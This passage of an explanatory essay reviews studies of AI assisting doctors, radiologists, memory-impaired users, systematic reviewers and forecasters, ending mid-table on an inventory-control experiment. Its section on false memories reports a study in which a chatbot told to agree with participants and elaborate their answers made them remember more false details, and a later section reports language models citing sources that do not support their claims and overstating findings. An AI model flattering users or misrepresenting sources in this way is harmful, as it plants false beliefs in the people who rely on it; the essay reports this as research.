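The first three trials found a statistically significant gain in overall detection, but the last three did not. Only the largest trial found a significant gain in detecting advanced adenomas. In the trial with 1,261 patients, the comparison group had a second person watching the screen, so the small difference suggests that the software helped about as much as a second observer. A smaller meta-analysis, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Versus Standard Colonoscopy in the Early Detection*, pooled nine trials and could not rule out that AI made no difference to the detection rate (odds ratio 1.24, 95 per cent confidence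 interval 0.98 to 1.58).

Evidence from ordinary hospital work is harder to interpret. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the adenoma detection rate* (Bernhofer, Prosenz and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies at one Austrian hospital before and after it installed detection software. The detection rate rose from 32.3 to 41.0 per cent overall, and it doubled among trainees, from 21.5 to 42.9 per cent. But the rate for advanced adenomas also doubled, from 7.9 to 16.8 per cent, a far larger rise than the randomised trials would suggest. More patients in the later period had come to have a known polyp removed (15.2 per cent, against a recorded 6.5 per cent), although the earlier records often lacked a reason for the visit. Some of the improvement probably came from this change in patients.

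It is also unclear which doctors gain most. In a Danish trial with 795 participants, experienced doctors found significantly more adenomas with AI, but less experienced doctors did not. The Austrian figures for trainees suggest the opposite pattern.

In the meta-analysis of 28 trials, doctors with AI also removed 39 per cent more hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless. Each removal takes time, creates laboratory work and carries a small risk of bleeding. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the software may be poor at distinguishing these polyps from adenomas. The Danish trial found no significant increase in the removal of harmless tissue, so the effect may vary with the software or the doctors' habits.

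Detecting more adenomas is meant to prevent cancer. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that each additional percentage point in the detection rate is associated with a 3 per cent lower risk of cancer after a colonoscopy. This association may not hold when AI raises the rate, because doctors with high detection rates may be more thorough in every respect, while the extra adenomas found with AI are mainly very small, and many would never have become cancer. Only a trial that follows patients for years could settle the question, and Zhang and colleagues found a lack of long-term outcome data. None of the colonoscopy trials described here showed that AI led to fewer cancers or deaths.

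### Which mammograms get a second reader

Breast screening provides stronger evidence, because a Swedish trial followed women for two years after their scans. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this procedure or to one supported by AI. The AI procedure, which Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes, works as follows:

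1. Software analyses each mammogram and gives it a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. If the score is between 1 and 9, one radiologist reads the mammogram. If it is 10, two do.
3. The software also marks suspicious areas for the radiologists to consider.
4. The radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

Every woman's scan therefore still had at least one human reader. The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. Readers missed some of these cancers, and others grew after the scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. The figure for cancers found at screening comes from an earlier analysis of the same women, summarised in *Augmentation or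 erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026).

| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading work fell by 44 per cent. Where standard screening needs 200 readings for 100 women, the AI procedure needed about 112.

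The trial tested whether the AI procedure was at least not much worse, and the researchers had decided in advance that an increase of 20 per cent in interval cancers would be too much. The procedure passed that test. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, an estimated ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Lund University presents these final results as "fewer missed cancer cases", but chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more, so the trial did not show that the procedure reduces them.

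Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not otherwise have appeared within two years. Some would have been found at a later screening, perhaps when they were harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm. Finding those is overdiagnosis, which exposes women to unnecessary treatment. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and are more likely to stay harmless. That is mildly reassuring, but as Sánchez points out, none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

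MASAI tested the scores and the marks together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The screening service did better with AI than without it, but no group had AI read the scans alone, so we also can't tell whether the radiologists improved on what the software would have achieved by itself.

### Who decides where people look

The AI in this trial directed the radiologists' attention. Its marks drew their eyes to particular places in the image, and its scores determined which women's scans would have a second reader. Every scan had two readers under the old procedure, but most had only one under the new procedure because the software scored them below 10. The radiologists still decided whom to recall, although whoever chose that cut-off had already decided which scores would lead to a second reading.

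This works only as well as the ranking. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested two versions of such software on past scans from Norway. The older version, which MASAI used, gave a score of 10 to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer version gave it to 93.5 per cent. But both gave that score to only about 45 per cent of the cancers that had appeared between screenings. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the women with those cancers would have had their scans read by only one radiologist.

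A second reader could not have caught all of these cancers, because some are invisible at the time of the scan. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the scans of 46 women with interval cancers and judged that 41 per cent showed no sign of cancer. The AI marked the correct place in 35 per cent of the 46 cases. In another 24 per cent it gave a fairly high score but marked the wrong place. Such a mark could draw a radiologist away from the cancer or make her study the whole image more carefully. The study does not show which, because the AI analysed the scans only after radiologists had read them.

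A hospital can also add AI without reducing the attention radiologists give each scan. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial called ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read every scan without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's score was above a set level, the scan went to a meeting of radiologists even when neither reader had flagged it. This procedure performed better than the usual one. It also protects a woman whose scan the software scores too low, because two radiologists still read it. Unlike MASAI's procedure, it does not save radiologists' time, which matters in the many countries where radiologists are scarce.

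### When the AI gives a probability

A mark on an image invites the doctor to look again at something she can check. AI can also give her a probability, which she then has to combine with her own opinion. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well radiologists do this. (They are a different group from Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, whose model of prediction and judgement appeared earlier.)

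They recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. The experiment varied two other kinds of information, which gave four conditions:

| | Without the patient's history | With the patient's history |
|---|---|---|
| **Without AI** | X-ray only | X-ray and history |
| **With AI** | X-ray and AI probabilities | X-ray, history and AI probabilities |

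The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, while the AI had only the X-ray. To see how AI changed individual radiologists' assessments, the researchers had some participants assess the same patients under each condition, with sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers.

Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each answer with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with that panel, and the panel could be wrong.

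By this measure, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved their estimates closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's history made them 4 per cent more accurate on average. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, and the AI was better than most of them at reading the image, so the two should do well together. A statistical combination of the AI's probabilities and the radiologists' unaided answers was more accurate than the AI alone, but the radiologists did not reach that accuracy when they used the AI's probabilities themselves.

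The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. AI also helped when radiologists had been unsure, but hurt when they had been confident, usually correctly, that the condition was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. They work with odds, the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent, and describe a radiologist's final estimate as

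log(final odds) = *d* × log(her own odds) + *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence).

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its reading would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. A radiologist who combined this evidence perfectly with her own judgement would give both full weight (*b* = *d* = 1) and count only what the AI added to what she already knew. In the best-fitting model, the weight on the radiologists' own judgement, *d*, was 0.88, but the weight on the AI's evidence, *b*, was only 0.26. They gave too little weight to the AI, a mistake the paper calls automation neglect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) re-analysed the same data and also found this.

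The other mistake was to treat the AI's reading as separate evidence, although the AI and the radiologist had looked at the same X-ray. Suppose that one patient in ten has a certain condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 40 per cent, while the AI, responding to the same shadow, puts it at 30 per cent. Suppose also that 25 per cent of patients given this pair of estimates have the condition. The radiologist should then lower her estimate. But if she treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, she will see it as confirmation, because 30 per cent is three times the usual rate.

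| What she does with the AI's 30 per cent | Her final estimate |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 40% |
| Treats it as separate evidence and gives it full weight | 72% |
| Treats it as separate evidence, with the weights found in the experiment | About 50% |
| Combines the two correctly | 25% |

She would have been closer to the truth if she had never seen the AI's answer. In this example, giving the AI too little weight limits the damage. If giving it too little weight had been the radiologists' only mistake, they would still have gained from the AI, but less than they could have.

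This may help explain why AI improved detection in the colonoscopy and mammography trials but not here. When software marks a polyp the doctor overlooked, she can see for herself that something is there and does not have to work out how much the software's assessment overlaps with her own. A radiologist who sees only a figure such as "30 per cent" has nothing new to look at. Other differences between the studies could matter too, such as the age of the software (the chest X-ray model dates from 2019).

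### Giving each case to a person or to AI

If radiologists combine their own information badly with the AI's, a hospital may do better to assign each case to one or the other. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to assign cases, given the AI's reading of each X-ray and the cost of radiologists' time. In that assignment, most cases went either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see the AI's answer, and few went to a radiologist who did. This resembles learning to defer, but adds the option of withholding the AI's answer from the person who receives the case.

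The conclusion depends on the two mistakes. The researchers also found that if radiologists learned to combine the information correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI. The participants had seen fifty example cases with the AI's output before they started, much less practice than daily use would give them.

Radiologists' use of AI changes with time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the software's flags at first and 12 per cent by the second year. The number of scans that each radiologist read in a month nearly doubled, and patients' death rate did not change. The radiologists may have learned when the software was right, or they may have begun to check it less, which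 would be automation bias. Either way, by the second year they seemed less reluctant to accept AI than the radiologists in the experiment.

Two of the researchers from the chest X-ray experiment later tested the division of work outside medicine. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online experiment in which ordinary people judged whether statements were true or false. GPT-4o supplied the probability that each statement was true. Platforms that monitor what people post face the same task on a large scale, with far more statements to check than people to check them.

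The only measurement the method needs is how often people are right when they see a given AI probability. It compares this with how often the AI would be right by itself. Suppose the AI gives a statement a 95 per cent chance of being true. If its probabilities are reliable, its answer will be right 95 per cent of the time. If people who see this probability are right only 88 per cent of the time, because some of them overrule the AI, involving them lowers accuracy and the AI should decide. If the AI's probability is 55 per cent, its answer is barely better than a coin toss, and people who are right 70 per cent of the time should decide instead.

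The researchers used such measurements to predict how well five ways of dividing the work would perform, then tested all five on people. Every prediction came within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The most accurate arrangement let the AI decide when it was confident and gave people the remaining statements along with the AI's probability. But leaving out the probability made no detectable difference. Nearly all the benefit came from choosing well whether the AI or a person should judge each statement, and almost none came from people and AI working on the same statement.

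Showing people the AI's probability did help when they had to make every decision. A three-level signal, like a traffic light, worked about as well as the exact figure. People still underused the AI, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They gave the AI's figures roughly the right weight, unlike the radiologists, who gave the AI too little.

The researchers used the earlier measurements to estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best arrangement would still send some statements to people, though far fewer, and it would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. The estimate concerns untrained people checking factual statements, and a radiologist with access to the patient's history may have more to add.

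### What a finding is worth

All these comparisons measure how much people and AI find or how often they are right. A doctor also has to decide what to do about a finding. In the chest X-ray experiment, Agarwal and colleagues separately asked radiologists how likely a condition was and then whether to treat it or follow it up. That decision depends on how bad a missed disease would be compared with needless treatment, as in the biopsy example.

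Detection software for colonoscopy marks places that look like polyps, which answers neither question. Its makers have decided how closely something must resemble a polyp to be marked. If they make the software more sensitive, it will catch more adenomas but also mark more harmless tissue. The 39 per cent increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps suggests that some doctors treat a mark as a reason to remove what they see. Other software estimates whether a polyp is an adenoma. This better prediction could help doctors remove fewer harmless polyps, but it doesn't determine whether a particular patient should have a polyp removed.

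For example, the software would mark a three-millimetre adenoma in the same way in a patient of 50 and a frail patient of 88. A doctor might remove it from the younger patient, who has decades in which it could turn into cancer, but leave it in the older one, for whom bleeding from the removal is the more immediate danger.

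## Does AI help people remember and connect evidence?

Whether to remove a small polyp from a frail patient depends partly on facts that a camera can't show, such as what she told her doctor last year and what trials found in people her age. AI can help the doctor find these facts, but it can also omit or change them.

### Otto's notebook

People have long kept some of what they know outside their heads. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The extended mind* that a record kept this way can be part of a person's mind. They imagine Inga and Otto, who both want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and walks there too.

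Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers think the same is true of Otto before he opened his notebook, because it guides his actions as her memory guides hers. They point to four features of the case:

1. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
2. He can get the information easily.
3. He accepts what he reads there automatically.
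4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

They call the fourth condition arguable, since people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

The main objection is that Otto believes only that his notebook contains the address, and learns the address when he looks it up. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds a pointless step, like explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her memory. Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The Bounds of Cognition*, object that a tool does not become part of someone's thinking just because they depend on it, and that marks in a notebook, unlike thoughts, have meaning only because people give them meaning.

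Whoever is right, the four conditions are a useful test of whether a person can rely on a record as they would on their own memory.

| Condition | Otto's notebook | An AI memory assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Regularly consulted | He carries it everywhere | Possible on a phone, if it was recording at the time |
| Easy to use | He turns to the page | A short question is enough, but the search may miss the right record |
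| Accepted automatically | He trusts his own entries | Possible, but the answer may be wrong |
| Accepted in the past | He wrote each entry | The software chose what to keep and how to word it |

The last two conditions are connected. Otto has reason to trust an entry without checking it because he wrote it himself and it hasn't changed since. Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019) point out in *AI Extenders* that AI tools, unlike a notebook, carry out cognitive processes of their own. An assistant selects and rewrites information, so its user may be accepting a sentence she has never seen before. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into his notebook, a question that comes up every day for users of AI assistants.

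People may not remember which ideas came from AI. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, then write a sentence about each. Participants did each step either alone or with a chatbot. A week later, they reread the sentences and said where the ideas had come from. When they had done both steps alone, they were correct about 92 per cent of the time. When the chatbot had helped with the idea but they had written the sentence themselves, they were correct only 38 per cent of the time and usually claimed the idea as entirely their own. Unlike in ordinary use, participants working with the chatbot could only paste its text and delete parts of it.

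A doctor who makes this mistake might treat an AI's suggestion as her own independent opinion. If the AI later repeats the suggestion, she would count the same evidence twice, like the radiologists who treated the AI's reading of an X-ray as separate from their own.

### From a conversation to an answer

Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *REMORA*, describe a voice assistant for people with memory problems. It works in four steps:

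1. **Record.** Software turns speech into text and works out who is speaking.
2. **Index.** A language model picks out passages that may matter later, such as appointments, instructions and where someone put an object. It summarises each passage and stores the summary with the original words, the speaker and the time. It discards small talk.
3. **Retrieve.** When the user asks a question, the software looks for records that share its words, have a similar meaning, involve the same people or places, or are recent.
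4. **Summarise.** A language model answers from the best matches, then shortens the answer. Its instructions are to say that the memory is not available if the records do not support an answer.

The third step needs several kinds of search because each fails on some questions. Matching words can find an unusual drug name, but it fails if the user asks about "tablets" and the record says "medicine". Each search produces a ranked list, and a record's score is the sum of 1/(60 + its rank) over all the lists that include it. A record that is third on one list and fifth on another scores 1/63 + 1/65, or about 0.031, while a record that is first on one list and absent from the others scores 1/61, or about 0.016.

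Each step can introduce an error. Suppose a doctor says, "Take 15 milligrams after dinner, unless you feel dizzy."

| Step | Possible error | What the patient might hear later |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The software mishears "15" as "50" | "50 milligrams after dinner, unless you feel dizzy" |
| Index | The summary omits the condition | "15 milligrams after dinner" |
| Retrieve | The search finds last year's instruction | "10 milligrams at breakfast" |
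| Summarise | The model shortens the answer too much | "15 milligrams" |

Jawaid and colleagues measured errors in the first step, transcription. The software got 5.7 per cent of words wrong in clear recordings of people reading English aloud, and 12.3 per cent with more difficult voices and recordings. A slight echo, like that in an ordinary room, raised the error rate on the clear recordings to 10 per cent. Nearly all the errors were wrong words, and the software left out at most 4 words in 1,000. Wrong words can be harder for a reader to notice than gaps, because the sentence may still be fluent and believable.

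The assistant shows the transcript passage with its answer, so the user can spot a bad summary. But if the software transcribed the doctor's words incorrectly, the passage and the answer will both contain the error, and only the sound recording would reveal it. A user with memory loss may also be unable to check the answer against what she remembers.

Another problem is that the software always ranks some record first, even when the user asks about a conversation it never recorded. Jawaid and colleagues therefore built 250 test questions, 70 of which have no answer in the records. They have not yet measured how often the assistant finds the right record or declines to answer when it should. Ten people with memory difficulties tried the assistant in scripted situations, where direct questions usually retrieved the right information.

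### Do memory aids help?

Experiments with other aids are also small, and some measure only how well people think they remember. MIT Media Lab's *Memoro* describes a headset that records conversations and answers spoken questions about them. In a laboratory study, 20 people heard detailed introductions to fictional characters, then discussed the characters with a researcher. They rated their confidence in their recall at 80 out of 100 when they could ask the headset questions, compared with 43 without it. The researchers did not score what participants actually recalled.

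The headset answered correctly 84 per cent of the time and incorrectly about 7 per cent of the time. The rest were "don't know" answers and speech-recognition errors. When participants instead pressed a button to have the headset guess what they wanted to know, it gave wrong answers 24 per cent of the time, usually because it had misinterpreted the conversation. The study used a version of GPT-3, so current models would probably guess better.

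Ten people aged 60 to 86 later wore a newer version for ten days. Together they used it more than 460 times, or about five times a day each. They evidently found it useful, but these figures don't measure whether they remembered more or missed fewer appointments.

*AR Secretary Agent* (El Haddad, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested glasses that help wearers recall who someone is and what they last talked about. It reports that memory improved by "up to" 20 per cent among 13 participants, which is the best result rather than the average. The benefit is easier to measure in a narrower task, such as finding objects. Fifteen people aged 62 to 96 found more objects in their own homes, and found them faster, with a voice aid than without one.

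### How AI can create false memories

An aid that gives a wrong answer can also change what its user remembers. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Three of the four groups then answered 25 questions through a survey, a chatbot that only asked the questions, or a chatbot that also commented on the answers. The researchers had instructed the last chatbot to agree with participants and reinforce their answers. Five of the questions were misleading. For example, one was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

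The table gives the share of the five false details that participants later remembered as real.

| Group | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions before the memory test | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot that only asked questions | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The two chatbots asked the same questions, so the difference of about 10 points on the first day came from the comments. After a week, the group that had talked to the agreeable chatbot was still more confident in its false memories than the group that had answered no questions.

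Altered pictures can have a similar effect. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed another 200 people 24 photographs, then showed them again in one of four versions. In two of these, AI had changed 12 of the photographs, for example by adding a military vehicle. When asked about the originals, people who had seen the unchanged photographs twice had false memories of 2.3 of the 12 on average, compared with 3.8 for people who saw the edited photographs and 4.6 for those who saw AI-generated videos made from them. Labelling the images "AI-enhanced" did not prevent this.

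In both experiments, the researchers deliberately introduced false details, so the results don't measure how often an ordinary assistant would create false memories. They do suggest that a witness or patient should give her own account first, and that the software should keep it unchanged.

### Does an accurate record make people remember less?

Otto's use of his notebook is an example of cognitive offloading, or using something outside the head to do mental work. Even an accurate record might lead people to remember less. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011), in *Google Effects on Memory*, asked people to type trivia into a computer. Those who believed the computer would erase the trivia remembered more of it than those who believed the computer would save it. In another experiment, people who had just faced hard trivia questions were slower to name the colour of computer-related words, possibly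 because they were already thinking of looking up the answers.

In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Science Experiments in Nature and Science*, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) failed to reproduce the second finding. Hesselmann (2020) also found no conclusive evidence for it in *No Conclusive Evidence That Difficult General Knowledge Questions Cause a "Google Stroop Effect"*.

The finding about saved information has held up better, but it depends on people perceiving the saving process as reliable (Schooler and Storm, 2021, *Saved Information Is Remembered Less Well Than Deleted Information*). Zindulka and colleagues also cite a small study in which people who wrote essays with a language model recalled less of their own text than people who wrote unaided or with a search engine.

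Offloading can help memory too. In *Saving-Enhanced Memory*, Storm and Stone (2015) found that people who saved one file before studying another remembered more of the second. It may therefore be worth forgetting something that is easy to look up, leaving aside whether people who offload for years lose skills. But a doctor who has forgotten that a patient once reacted badly to a drug may not realize there is something to look up.

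### Connecting separate findings

Sometimes nobody has thought to look for a useful connection. In *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, the information scientist Don Swanson (1986) brought together two sets of medical papers that researchers had not connected. One set reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and the other that people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder that affects the fingers and toes, tend to have unusually viscous blood. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help these patients.

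AI can search far more papers for such links than a person can read, but it can connect only the papers it finds. If it has a 95 per cent chance of finding each relevant paper, independently of the others, it has about a 90 per cent chance of finding both papers in a two-paper link. For a link that depends on four papers, the chance of finding all four is about 81 per cent.

### A thousand abstracts

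In a systematic review, researchers try to find every study on a question and combine the results. They search databases, screen the abstracts (short summaries), and then read the relevant papers in full. Suppose a search returns 1,000 abstracts, 50 of them relevant. An AI tool that finds 95 per cent of relevant abstracts on average might find 47 of these and miss 3. Suppose it also wrongly keeps 95 of the 950 irrelevant abstracts.

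The reviewer now has to read 142 abstracts instead of 1,000, which saves her more than 14 hours at a minute each. But she can't tell from those 142 that the tool missed any relevant studies, because they would look the same if the 47 it found were the only ones that existed. The missed studies are among the 858 abstracts the tool rejected.

She could check a random sample of those, but if she reads 100, she has only a 31 per cent chance of seeing any of the three missed studies. Finding none would not prove much, because the rejected pile could plausibly contain as many as 23 relevant studies (at the 95 per cent confidence level), which would mean the tool had found only about two-thirds of all the relevant studies. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the three, she would have to read about 540 rejected abstracts, which would use up most of the time she had saved.

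She can check with less work whether the tool finds studies she already knows are relevant. But these may be famous and easier to find than the rest.

Human reviewers miss studies too. *Single-Reviewer Abstract Screening Missed 13 Percent of Relevant Studies* (Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial in which one person screening abstracts missed 13 per cent of relevant studies and two people screening each abstract missed about 3 per cent. With 50 relevant studies, one reviewer would miss six or seven and two would miss one or two. The tool in the example would do better than one person but not as well as two.

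Some AI systems may already be better than two human reviewers at finding relevant studies. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI system found 96.7 per cent of relevant studies, while pairs of human reviewers found 81.7 per cent. Both were about equally good at rejecting irrelevant studies. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the system's developers ran the comparison themselves, and their human reviewers missed far more studies than the pairs in the earlier trial.

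A reviewer could also screen all 1,000 abstracts herself and keep any that either she or the AI accepts. If she misses 13 per cent of the relevant studies, the AI misses 5 per cent and their errors are unrelated, together they will miss less than 1 per cent. They will probably miss somewhat more in practice, because a badly written abstract can mislead both. She would find more studies this way but save no reading time.

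The number of missed studies also matters less than what they contain. Missing three small studies out of 50 would barely change the average result if they agreed with the other 47. But if only those three reported a rare and serious side effect, the reviewer could wrongly conclude that the treatment is safe.

### From papers to conclusions

Once AI has found the studies, it can summarise them. Errors at this stage are easier to catch because the reviewer can compare a claim with its source. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, checked whether the sources that language models cited supported their answers to medical questions. About 30 per cent of the statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported by the sources it cited, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

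A summary can also cite the right paper and still overstate its findings. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. Most of the models tended to state findings more broadly than the originals did, even when instructed to be accurate. For example, "the treatment was effective in this group" might become "the treatment is effective". The odds of containing a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for AI summaries as for summaries written by people.

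Companies have since replaced many of the models in these two studies, but the problem may remain. Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to overgeneralise more than older ones.

How a reviewer uses such a tool also affects whether she learns where it fails. In an example from Hernández-Orallo and Vold, a person who translates by working back and forth with the software learns where it fails and corrects it. A reviewer could similarly learn where the tool's summaries fail by opening the papers behind important claims, but not by reading only the finished text.

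For instance, a trial might find that removing small polyps prevented some cancers over ten years in people aged 50 to 65. If an AI summarizes this as "removing small polyps prevents cancer", it leaves out the age range and the ten-year period, which a doctor needs to know when her patient is 88 and frail.

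## Does AI help people compare alternatives before they choose?

A doctor who knows her patient is 88 and frail may still be unsure whether to remove a polyp, check it again in a year or leave it alone. AI can help her compare these alternatives by forecasting the outcome of each, simulating how people would respond, or proposing one she had not considered.

### Forecasting with an assistant

In a randomised experiment, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested whether a language model makes ordinary people better forecasters. In November 2023, 991 people recruited online answered six questions about the end of that year, such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. Everyone could consult a chatbot, and chance decided which one they had:

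- GPT-4 Turbo, with instructions to forecast like a "superforecaster", a person with an exceptional record of predicting events
- GPT-4 Turbo, with instructions to be overconfident and ignore how often similar things had happened before
- an older, weaker model, with instructions not to give forecasts at all

People with the good assistant made errors that were 24 per cent smaller on average than those of people with the weaker model. People with the deliberately biased assistant did just as well, with errors 28 per cent smaller. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, strongly affected this result. Without it, errors were 41 per cent smaller with the good assistant and 29 per cent smaller with the biased one, a significant difference.

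Surprisingly, the bad advice helped. When the researchers asked the biased assistant the six questions directly, its answers were 13 to 471 per cent too high. But its users seem to have done more than copy. Its direct answer about the number of commercial flights was 46 per cent too high, yet its users made the smallest errors of any group on that question. Perhaps a rough figure and some reasoning to argue with are useful even when both are poor. The experiment can't confirm this, and because every group had a chatbot, it doesn't show how much people gained over working without AI. It also doesn't show whether they outperformed GPT-4 Turbo.

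### AI against the best human forecasters

AI forecasters have improved greatly since then. The best are language models inside software that splits a question into parts, searches for news and data, and combines several forecasts. In 2026 they roughly matched the best human forecasters, though each comparison has a weakness.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores forecasts of future events. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, the superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation that the institute admits grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to using the 2024 predictions as a baseline, although Good Judgment sells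 superforecasts and has an interest in the answer. The comparison is also complicated by some questions that came from prediction markets, where people bet on events, because forecasters saw the market price. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, calculated that by August no forecaster on ForecastBench had demonstrably done better than that price.

Live contests don't rely on a frozen baseline. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, effectively a tie, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten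 professionals still outscored every individual AI system.

These contests don't show whether a professional makes a good AI forecaster more accurate. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI, which could well help if the two make different errors. But Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. If the professionals in these contests did so, then people using AI tied with AI alone, which would suggest that the people added little.

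### What would happen if

Comparing options requires a forecast of what would happen under each one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a test of an AI forecaster on a question prompted by a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections such as colds. After five minutes of research, the AI estimated a 7 per cent chance that such infections would halve in the United States by 2040. A donor would need more than that figure to decide, because she needs to know the chance both with and without her money. Her money would add one percentage point if those chances were 7 and 6 per cent, but six points if they were 7 and 1 per cent.

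AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasting questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with experts at the institute. The tests took place about a year before the article. The experts thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions but expected it to improve gradually.

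Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Doctors order biopsies for patients with suspicious scans, so patients who have biopsies are more likely to die of cancer than patients who don't. An AI that accurately reported this difference would make biopsies look dangerous. The doctor needs to know what a biopsy would change for a particular patient.

One remedy is to compare patients who are alike in other respects, such as age, history and how the scan looks. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, which is too many to ask a person about but feasible to ask an AI about. At least one company does something similar, though no studies show how well it works. The institute is testing AI forecasters on a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

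### Ordering stock

People may have more to add when they make the same kind of choice repeatedly and see the results. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* tested this in a classroom, where 69 participants managed the stock of one fashion product at a time in games based on real sales. In each period they saw their stock, the orders on the way, past demand, the date and a description of the product, then decided how much to order. They earned money on each sale, paid to store leftover stock, and lost any sale they couldn't fill.

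A standard operations-research algorithm for planning orders estimated demand from past sales and recommended an order. In some arrangements, a language model then revised that order to account for things like the season. Scores are profit as a share of what a player would earn by meeting all demand with nothing left to store.

| Who decides | Score |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.376 |
| Language model, after seeing the algorithm's order | 0.482 |
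| Person, after seeing the algorithm's order | 0.466 |
| Person, after seeing both recommendations and the model's reasons | 0.534 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

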